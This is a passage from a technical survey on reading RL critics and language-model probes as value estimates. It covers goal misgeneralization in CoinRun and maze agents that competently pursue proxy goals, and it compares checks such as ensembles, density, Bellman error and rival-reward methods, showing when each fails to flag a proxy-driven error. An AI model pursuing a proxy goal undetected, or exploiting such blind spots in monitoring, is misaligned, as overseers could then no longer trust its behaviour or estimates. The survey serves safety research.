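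Of the three, only Xu and colleagues changed the activations. They set the value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. Accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across four layers. It was 74.6% when they removed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% when they removed neurons selected by a probe for the next token. In a test on one layer, accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than four points.

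The value neurons matter for reasoning, but this doesn't show that they represent value, because removing anything else that multi-step reasoning requires would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations.

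A more specific test would raise or lower the supposed value and check whether behaviour that should depend on it changes as expected. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to this. The researchers trained language models in a maze of emotionally neutral symbols and extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The punishment direction promotes words for failure and impossibility, and adding it to the activations in tasks unrelated to the maze leads the models to describe themselves negatively. The reward direction was also more active on correct than on incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even at similar levels of confidence. This is better evidence for a general signal of how well things are going, but that signal isn't a calibrated estimate of expected reward.

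### Separating success from its correlates

Many sets of factual questions combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data end, so a probe can predict errors by detecting recent dates. To test for this, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added 153 questions about obscure older facts, which the models also often get wrong. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was then only 2.4 points higher than that of the best predictor without hidden states, and 2.5 points lower on the obscure questions alone. Both differences are within the noise. The comparison was strict because one of the predictors was given each question's category (well known, obscure or recent).

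Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out difficulty and topic as explanations for a difference in a probe's scores. A probe on the prompt can't be tested this way because it gives both answers the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) therefore reads the first 48 tokens of answers to logic puzzles, using only answers that have not yet stated a conclusion. The model is Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token.

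Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, but on a second set of 1,164 questions, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states. In 73 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (standard error about 5 points). This is clearly better than chance, and question difficulty can't explain it. But a language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text. The test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model. Kirin also tried, without success, to improve the model's answers by pushing its activations along directions taken from probes.

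### Moving a probe to other tasks

Most published tests of probe transfer are between similar tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a probe for a Llama model on MATH500 and applied it to GSM8K. Both sets contain short maths problems with a single checkable answer, and the main difference is that GSM8K is easier. The probe's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.692, only slightly above the 0.661 obtained from question length.

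AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the probe's estimates were still accurate. In single attempts, the Llama model solved about 47% of MATH500 and 91% of GSM8K. If the probe's average output stayed near 0.47 on GSM8K, it would be about 44 percentage points too low, and the AUROC would not be affected.

Value neurons found on MATH500, GSM8K and ARC (school science questions) also overlap far more than expected by chance. This suggests that the same neurons are informative on all three, but a probe's weights for them could still be wrong on a new task.

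Kazei tested whether probes transferred between three sets of short factual questions. With a Llama model, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but with Qwen and Gemma models they did not transfer. One possible reason is that Llama's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Successful transfer in one model is therefore weak evidence that probes will transfer in another.

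*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of datasets. A probe trained on trivia questions predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' own stated confidence did. The probe was clearly weaker on maths, which is a much larger shift. Lugoloobi and colleagues report its AUROC on GSM8K as about 0.6 to 0.7, but they did not test transfer between maths and code themselves.

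## Value estimates under the shifts that cause goal misgeneralization

An observer may want to use an agent's value estimates to infer its goal as well as to predict its performance. Inferring the goal matters most under goal misgeneralization, when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

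Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reproduced this behaviour in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose rightward moves and jumps at random. They think the agent's small lead came from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

An agent that has lost its competence fails differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and kept losing reward,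 so its return was worse than if it had done nothing.

To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a path is better explained by a policy that seeks some reward or by a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. In a test on artificial paths in a grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking policy, and a path that wandered at random had 7%. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if its paths look goal-seeking but its reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't define "low". Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well.

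An agent's return falls both when it stops acting competently and when it competently pursues a different goal. If the critic still predicts success, it overestimates the return in both cases, so an overestimate alone can't show which failure occurred.

### Why the training loss can't tell the coin from the wall

Let R be the intended reward and R′ the proxy, and suppose they agree on every transition in the training data. In CoinRun, R pays for touching the coin and R′ for reaching the end of the level. The Monte Carlo targets are then equal, because they add up the same numbers:

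r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r′₁ + γr′₂ + γ²r′₃ + …

The TD targets r + γV(s′) and r′ + γV(s′) are equal too, since the same network supplies V(s′). The critic's loss is therefore the same function of its weights under either reward. Two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, one rewarded for coins and the other for reaching the end, produce identical critics. The actors are also identical, because they are trained on the same rewards and value estimates. Inspecting the finished agent therefore cannot show which reward its designers intended.

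When the coin and the wall are in different places, the critic's output depends on the network and the optimizer. Suppose the estimate is a weighted sum of a coin signal and a wall signal, both present at the end of every training level, where the return is 1. Fitting the training data requires only that the two contributions add up to 1. If both signals have strength 1 and both weights start at 0, gradient descent changes the weights equally, and each object contributes 0.5. If the wall's signal is three times as strong, its weight also grows three times as fast, so the wall contributes 0.9 and the coin 0.1. On a test level, the critic then assigns a value of 0.1 to a coin by itself and 0.9 to a wall without a coin.

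Actors must also break such ties, and they do so in different ways. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalized by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from an earlier stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. The training reward alone is therefore not enough to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

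### How many levels it takes to separate them

The true goal and the proxy rarely agree on every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

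Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for returns between 0 and 1. They show that if training guarantees only a return within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, then training may produce a policy that, in deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly but loses more than βC of the true return.

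The training loss also only slightly favours a critic that has learned the intended goal over one that has learned the proxy. If the values under the two goals differ by 1 in a share p of the training states, learning the proxy adds p to the critic's mean squared error. That is 0.02 if p is 2%, and 0.00001 if p is one in 100,000. By comparison, if the agent succeeds in 90% of levels, chance variation in the outcomes alone contributes 0.09.

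A few distinguishing levels can be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, their agents missed it much less often on the test levels, and higher percentages helped more. But in a maze where the cheese appeared at random within a region around one corner, the agent still used the location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the critics improved too.

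Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses levels with high regret for the agent to train on. It soon chooses levels where the cheese is not in the corner, since the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 there. Because the policy can see the level, a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of this ideal loses at most ε of return in any level, so no shift among these levels can cause it to misgeneralize badly.

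The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents misgeneralized in the corner and key tasks until the share reached about 10%. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalized correctly in the corner task at 1%. The most flexible of these methods, which also edits levels to create similar ones, succeeded in all three tasks at every share tested when it was given the exact best return.

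Without this knowledge, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key task. It used the highest return from any attempt at a level as its estimate of the best possible return. If three chests can be opened but the agent reliably opens one and no attempt has opened more, the estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2. The adversary then fails to select the levels the agent needs to train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network's predictions might improve the estimates. But a value network that had learned the proxy could undervalue cheese outside the corner and so hide the regret.

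### What the CoinRun critic valued

Langosco and colleagues also compared the average output of their CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic therefore seems to have attributed nearly all the value to the end of the level. If it had attributed the value equally to the coin and the wall, removing the coin at the end of a level would have halved the value there.

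This comparison was between value estimates, with no measured returns to check them against, but the game's rules determine one of the true values. An agent that reaches the end without the coin and never turns back earns no further reward, so its true value there is 0.

The researchers then made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the value output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The maps are weaker evidence than the image comparison because the direction of an effect was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. Langosco and colleagues therefore concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

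In the last experiment, the agent could walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and was lower after it passed through. An agent that sought the states its critic valued most would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. This agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently, the critic's proxy was the wall and the actor's was moving right.

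The actor and critic differed even though they shared a convolutional network and had separate layers only on top of it. A PPO actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so the critic influences it only through training. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so no update trained the actor on what to do beyond the wall.

### Three questions for one number

Suppose an agent plays 100 test levels. It hits the coin in passing in 59, reaches the end without it in 36, and dies in 5. Its critic outputs 0.95 at the start of each level. (The example ignores discounting.)

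The estimate is 0.36 too high as a forecast of the designers' reward, because the agent collects only 59 coins. It does exactly predict how often the agent achieves the goal the policy learned, since the agent gets through 95 levels alive. But an observer can read the estimate this way only after discovering that the critic tracks the end of the level and not the coin.

Inferring the agent's goal instead requires knowing which features change the value estimate. A critic that is wrong about coins can still help with this. The real CoinRun critic assigned high value to the end of the level, roughly where the agent was heading, so an observer who had noticed this would have expected the agent to run past the coin.

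The same observer would have wrongly predicted, in all 114 cases, that the agent would stop at the permeable wall. The critic's values would have led the observer to roughly the right place but the wrong rule for the agent's behavior. Value estimates should predict behavior better for agents that act on them directly, such as a DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Langosco and colleagues did not test such an agent.

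A high value estimate also doesn't show whether the agent wants something as an end or as a means. In another of their tasks, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Even a perfectly accurate critic would have assigned a high value to collecting keys in training, since each key opened a chest. A jump in value at a key could therefore occur whether the agent wants to open chests or to collect keys.

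*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the same confusion in reward design. In its main example, even a small reward for an intermediate step can make it optimal to stay at that step and hardly ever pursue the final goal.

The reward implied by a value function, V(s) minus γ times the expected next value, can help show whether the critic values an event in itself or only for what follows. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate is 8.1 just before the agent picks up a key and 9 just after. The implied reward for picking up the key is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, so the critic values the key only for what comes later. However, this calculation describes only the critic, and the actor may still have learned to collect keys for their own sake.

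### Do values and goals fail together?

If value estimates failed under exactly the shifts that cause goal misgeneralization, their accuracy would be evidence of whether the agent had learned the right goal. The two mixed cases in this table would then have to be impossible.

| | Agent pursues the intended goal | Agent pursues another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value is right | Corridor agent that uses only the distance to the end, after the lamp moves | CoinRun agent whose critic has been refitted on test levels |
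| Value is wrong | KataGo, confident of winning while its ring is lost | CoinRun agent with its original critic |

In a constructed example, the actor is frozen and plays many levels with randomly placed coins, and the critic is retrained on the coins the actor collects. The critic can learn to output 0.59 at the start of a level and 0 once the agent has passed the coin. These estimates are accurate even though the agent still ignores the coin, because a value is the return expected under a given policy, whatever goal that policy pursues.

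Langosco and colleagues were describing a different case when they wrote that an actor could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true value function. Such a critic's estimates would depend on where the coin is. If the coin lay three steps behind the agent, the critic would output nearly the full reward, which is correct for an agent that would turn back for the coin. This agent wouldn't turn back, so the true value under its own policy is 0. Whether the critic is right therefore depends on which policy's value it is supposed to estimate.

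If an agent acts on its value estimates, accurate estimates can keep it from pursuing the wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and evaluate them before pursuing them. In such agents, a good evaluator can reject a target proposed because of faulty generalization, a check that the CoinRun actor lacked.

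In the opposite mixed case, the agent keeps the right goal but its value estimates are wrong. KataGo is a real example, since it misjudged its rings while still playing to win. On a slippery floor, the corridor agent also continues towards the right goal, but its estimates are now too high. The CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* may be a third example, because its critic briefly mistook a background shape for a coin and the agent's behaviour didn't change. But the coin was at the end of every level there, so we can't tell from this episode whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

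The word "precisely" is therefore wrong in both directions. The derivation supports the weaker claim that a shift separating the intended reward from a proxy puts both the actor and the critic at risk of failing, because training did not sufficiently favor the intended reward in either of them. It doesn't establish how often they fail together, and one critic in one game isn't enough to estimate that frequency.

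### Later studies of goals and critics

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 950-image comparison or the permeable-wall test. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the behavioural result as a baseline for ACE, a method that proposes alternative reward functions, but did not examine a critic. In most later work, researchers also look for goals in an agent's behaviour or policy.

Brown and Young let 298 agents choose between pairs of objects in unfamiliar mazes. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they fitted a score to each object and used the scores to predict choices that weren't used in the fitting. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, so these agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training hadn't covered. A simple model of the training history also predicted the preferences well.

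In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in a policy network that tracked the location of the cheese, and could redirect the agent by changing a single activation. The network pursued different goals in different contexts, which makes it harder to read a single goal from one number. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) looks for goal misgeneralization in policies built as decision trees, whose rules people can read directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes to study language-model agents, and notes that there is still no established method for attributing goals.

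The closest later study of a critic is *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* by Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026). They trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and edited single features of the game state to see how the value changed. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and created versions of each with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of states, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%.

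This critic had learned more than an association between diamonds and reward. The contrast with CoinRun fits the ambiguity argument, because Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so diamonds don't always appear in the same place.

The critic also used a shortcut, treating the inventory as a sign of how many rewards were left, because Crafter rewards each achievement only once and the agent has no memory. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states from the same episode. In 89.06% of 10,000 episodes, the critic gave both states a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. The shortcut is reasonable in normal play, since an agent that holds a stone pickaxe has almost certainly been rewarded for making one. But the inventory can outweigh more relevant information. The critic typically gave states with stone nearby a lower value when the agent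 held a wooden pickaxe than when it didn't, although the agent needs that pickaxe to collect the stone.

The critic's estimates matched the agent's behaviour in one respect. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and the estimate was negative just before 72% of those deaths. Lava ended the episode without a penalty, while staying alive risked losing more health. The behaviour stopped when Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying. The fault was in the reward, so this was not goal misgeneralization, but the negative estimates were a clue to the agent's behaviour. The researchers don't report how often the estimate was negative at other times, so it is unclear how strong that clue was.

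They also judged the critic by whether it ranked the edited states as the game's rules would suggest, and did not play on from those states to measure returns. They used an agent from a single training run and took the original states from the same kind of maps it was trained on. To run a test comparable to Langosco and colleagues', one would train the agent with diamonds always in one kind of place, then move the diamonds and record both where the agent goes and what its critic values.

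## Checks on a single value estimate at the time it is read

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing many estimates with measured returns. Someone reading a single estimate, such as a 95% chance of finishing a CoinRun level, often can't measure returns before deciding whether to trust it. Several easier checks exist, but most of them test whether the state is familiar or whether multiple estimates agree, and a wrong estimate can pass both kinds of test.

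### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of critics trained separately from different random starting weights. The observer gives each critic the same state and measures their disagreement as the standard deviation of their estimates. Training brings the estimates closer together where there are data, but they may still differ elsewhere. Pessimistic training subtracts this disagreement from the estimate, but here the observer only reads it. Ten critics need about ten times the training and memory of one, and each reading takes ten evaluations. According to *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), the disagreement correlates well with true errors. The paper proposes a single-model substitute that needs less computation.

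But the members of an ensemble can also agree in gaps between the data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) removed the middle third of each of eight standard regression datasets and tested how well uncertainty separated familiar inputs from badly predicted inputs in the gap. An ensemble of ten networks had an AUROC of 0.734. A method that trains networks to cancel fixed random functions at the training inputs reached 0.844. With this method, a large uncancelled remainder at a new input suggests that the data didn't cover it.

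The ensemble indicated the size of the error better than the alternative did, though both correlations were weak (0.304 and 0.176). This is plausible because the alternative uses only the locations of the inputs, not the training labels. So a check that detects unfamiliar inputs well can still rank errors poorly.

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out that the uncertainty of a bootstrapped value depends on the reliability of its targets as well as on whether training covered the state. Suppose a familiar state leads to one that never occurred in training. If all the critics learn from one shared target, they will agree on the familiar state's value even though the target was a guess. Their disagreement about the unseen state carries back to the familiar one only if each critic has its own targets.

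Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested value estimates directly, on a simulated pole swing-up task. They froze a policy, trained critics on its experience, and compared the critics' estimates with the average return from 16 continuations. With ordinary TD targets, the critics' uncertainty was almost the same in frequently and rarely visited states. When they trained the uncertainty separately from the reward prediction, it was low in familiar states and high elsewhere. This gave a better warning of unreliable estimates, but the estimates themselves were still poor in some rarely visited states.

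### Distance from the training data

A density check compares the state with stored training states. In the pole experiment, the density estimate used 30,000 visited states. The check takes little compute when a few numbers describe the state, but distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, so for images researchers usually train a separate anomaly detector. Because the check doesn't use the value estimate, it gives the same warning whether or not the critic generalized correctly. It also misses errors in familiar states, such as overestimation caused by maximizing over value estimates.

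*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested warning signals on CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. An agent trained with the coin at the right end of each level handed control to an expert whenever a signal crossed a threshold. One signal came from an anomaly detector, which learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. When the agent asked for help at the same rate, using the detector worked about as well as asking at random moments. Signals based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action did worse than random.

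The agent's internal features probably didn't represent the coin, so a novelty check on them couldn't flag a misplaced one. Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that received the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it. The novelty detector that received the raw screen did no better than the one that received the features, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. These experiments measured coins collected, not errors in value estimates.

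*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 23 methods, including anomaly detectors, for deciding when to ask for help, tested across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell substantially short of the best possible performance.

### Spread of the predicted returns

Some critics predict a probability for each possible return instead of only the average. Computing the spread of this distribution takes one evaluation of one critic, but the spread measures randomness in the environment. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this randomness, which more data can't reduce, from uncertainty due to missing data.

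Suppose a fair coin toss gives a return of either 0 or 10, and the training data contain 10,000 tosses. A good critic predicts returns with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, although the data determine the mean to within about 0.05. In a state absent from its training data, the same critic may output a narrow distribution around 9 when the true value is 0. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the correct spread is zero in every state, including those where the estimate is wrong.

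An ensemble of critics that each predict a distribution of returns can separate randomness in the return from uncertainty about its average. If two critics both predict 0 or 10 with equal probability, their averages agree and only the spread within each prediction is large. If one predicts 2 with certainty and the other 8, neither prediction has any spread, but the averages differ by 6. The spread within a prediction is still useful for judging how far a single return may fall from the average.

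### Agreement between successive estimates

The Bellman error compares an estimate with the reward and estimate one step later:

Bellman error = V(s) − E[r + γV(s′)]

Checking the Bellman error requires only one critic and a recorded or simulated next step. If e(s) is the value error, the estimate minus the true value, then the Bellman error equals e(s) − γE[e(s′)]. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors with the same sign at s and the next state s′ therefore largely cancel.

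With γ = 0.99, a critic whose estimates are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. A critic whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, because the size of the error is 0.01 when neighbouring estimates are off in the same direction and 1.99 when they are off in opposite directions. The check gives the same result for both critics, although the first is a hundred times less accurate. At this γ, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

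Missing data weaken the check further. As in the earlier offline example, estimates can have a Bellman error of 0 on every recorded transition and still depend on an arbitrary guess for an action absent from the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in standard robot simulations. The table shows their results for a running robot, with the value error expressed as a percentage of the average true value. The noisy data came from a version of the policy that took half of its actions at random and added noise to the others.

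| Training method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizes Bellman error directly | Policy's own | 0.96 | 3% |
| Minimizes Bellman error directly | Noisy | 0.09 | 50% |
| Fits targets from a fixed copy | Policy's own | 38.96 | 3% |
| Fits targets from a fixed copy | Noisy | 144.04 | 25% |

With direct minimization, the noisy data reduced the Bellman error to a tenth but made the value error many times larger. But Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when the data came from the policy itself and all the critics were trained with the same method.

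An agent with a learned model of its environment can extend the comparison over several steps. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated a state's value directly, then by using the model to predict one step ahead and adding the predicted reward to the estimated value of the next state, and so on up to five steps. The standard deviation of these estimates is the warning signal. It requires no extra networks and takes no more computation than planning with the model. In five Procgen games, the signal was higher on new levels than on training levels, where it was low, and it fell on new levels as the number of training levels increased. These averages show that the signal responds to novelty, but not that it identifies the individual states with the largest value errors.

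The model can repeat the critic's mistake. If the corridor's reward disappears after training, the old model still predicts a reward of 10 at the end. Three steps from the end, the critic's direct estimate and the estimates from looking one, two or three steps ahead are all 8.1, so they agree even though they are all wrong.

### Agreement across equivalent inputs

Another check compares estimates for several versions of a state that must all have the same value, as in the symmetry tests of Leela Chess Zero. It needs one evaluation per version and a rule that guarantees the equivalence. A contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong, as Fluri and colleagues stress. The rule can also be an inequality. For example, if every route to the goal passes through a particular state and success is the only reward, the chance of success from the start can't exceed the chance from that state.

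If the estimate predicts the agent's own results, the check also requires the policy to behave equivalently in both versions. An agent that has only learned to run right may fail in a mirrored level, so a lower estimate there would be correct. The check also misses any error that all versions share.

Grupen and colleagues compare the critic with the actor. They derive a second policy from the critic's values for the positions one move ahead and measure how far it differs from the actor's move probabilities. This shows when the critic and actor are inconsistent, but not which is wrong.

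### Playing on from the state

If the observer can restart from the state, has access to the policy and can measure the true reward, the most reliable check is to run the policy from that state and compare the returns with the estimate. This works regardless of why the estimate is wrong, but it requires many full episodes. If they are run in a simulator that differs from the real environment, the result applies only to the simulator.

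A few continuations are enough to expose a large error. Suppose the critic estimates a 95% chance of success and the agent fails in 7 of 16 continuations. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least that many failures would be only about 6 in a million. Smaller errors take more continuations to detect. A true success rate of 85% would typically produce two or three failures in 16, but a rate of 95% also produces at least two failures 19% of the time.

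### When every critic learns the same proxy

The checks that take less computation are weakest when training favours a proxy. In the earlier CoinRun example, the wall's signal was three times as strong as the coin's, and the wall came to contribute 0.9 of the value. If an ensemble of critics starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of from zero, small differences between the critics remain after training, because training determines only the sum of the two contributions. For a wall without a coin, their estimates average 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the agent has already passed the coin and never turns back, the true value is 0, so the error is about ten times the disagreement, and adding more critics of the same kind doesn't help.

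Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that ordinary ensembles fail in this way because each member tends to learn the same simple explanation of the data. Their method, DivDis, looks for rival explanations by training several output layers on a shared network. All the layers must fit the labelled training data, but their predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting must be statistically independent. Requiring opposite predictions wouldn't be enough, because a function and its negation can use the same feature. A person then labels a few of the cases on which the layers disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate output layer.

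One test of DivDis used image classification rather than value estimation. The models had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and every waterbird in the training images appeared against water. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble was right 34.8% of the time and DivDis was right 82.4% of the time.

The method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that an unsuitable mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. DivDis worked best when the true feature and the proxy agreed in half of the unlabelled cases. If the two agree in every case, no method of this kind can separate them. Choosing the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.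 *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports that forced disagreement can also reduce an ensemble's accuracy on familiar data.

### Rival rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information, moving mainly right and recording the first 50 steps of each. ACE used these recordings and the labelled training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

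A person then compared two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidate reward functions scored highly, and chose the one that matched the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function and got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent that maximized the average of both candidates got the coin in 65.42%.

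The choice supplies information that the training data lack. It also requires someone who knows the intended goal and can recognize it in the images. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain in detail how ACE forms its hypotheses. Two of the five authors work for the company Aligned AI.

An observer could check a value estimate by estimating the agent's return under each candidate, though Armstrong and colleagues didn't use the candidates this way. In the earlier example of 100 test levels, the two values would be 0.95 and 0.59. The gap would show that the estimate depends on an unresolved question about the reward, even if every critic in an ordinary ensemble outputs 0.95.

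### A reward that fails to arrive

A value estimate is also a prediction that an observer can check later. In the corridor without its reward, the critic predicts 10 for the last step and the agent receives 0. In a deterministic environment, one failure like this proves the estimate wrong. If a critic correctly predicted a 95% chance of success, a single failure would still occur 5% of the time, but two in a row would occur only 0.25% of the time if the episodes are independent.

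A missing reward shows that the forecast failed but not why. The reward may have changed, the agent may have acted badly, or the critic may have relied on a proxy. The evidence also comes late. In CoinRun, it comes only after the agent has passed the coin. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, the agent asked for help most often at the right wall. They suggest that it had detected the missing coin and reward. But the signal for asking came from its action probabilities, so the unfamiliar sight of a wall with no coin could also explain the requests.

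The check requires the true reward in deployment. A game can supply it, but a robot trained in a simulator may have no way to measure success in a real home. A learned reward model is a risky substitute because, if it has also learned to reward reaching the wall, it will output a reward there and the critic's prediction will appear correct.

### Which checks detect which failures

The table covers states unlike the training data, states where a proxy and the reward diverge, errors of similar size across many states, and rewards that change after training.

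| Check | Unfamiliar state | Wrong proxy | Widespread bias | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Often | Not if the critics share the proxy | No | No |
| Distance or density | Yes, if its inputs reveal the novelty | Only if the state looks unusual | No | No |
| Spread of returns | Not reliably | No | No | No |
| Bellman error on recorded data | Not reliably | No | Weakly | No |
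| Agreement with a learned model | Often | Not if the model shares the proxy | Weakly | No |
| Agreement across equivalent inputs | Sometimes | Only if the versions differ in the proxy | No | No |
| Rival hypotheses | Not designed for this | Yes, if one hypothesis is right | No | No |
| Missing reward | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards, often over many episodes | Afterwards |
| Playing on with the true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
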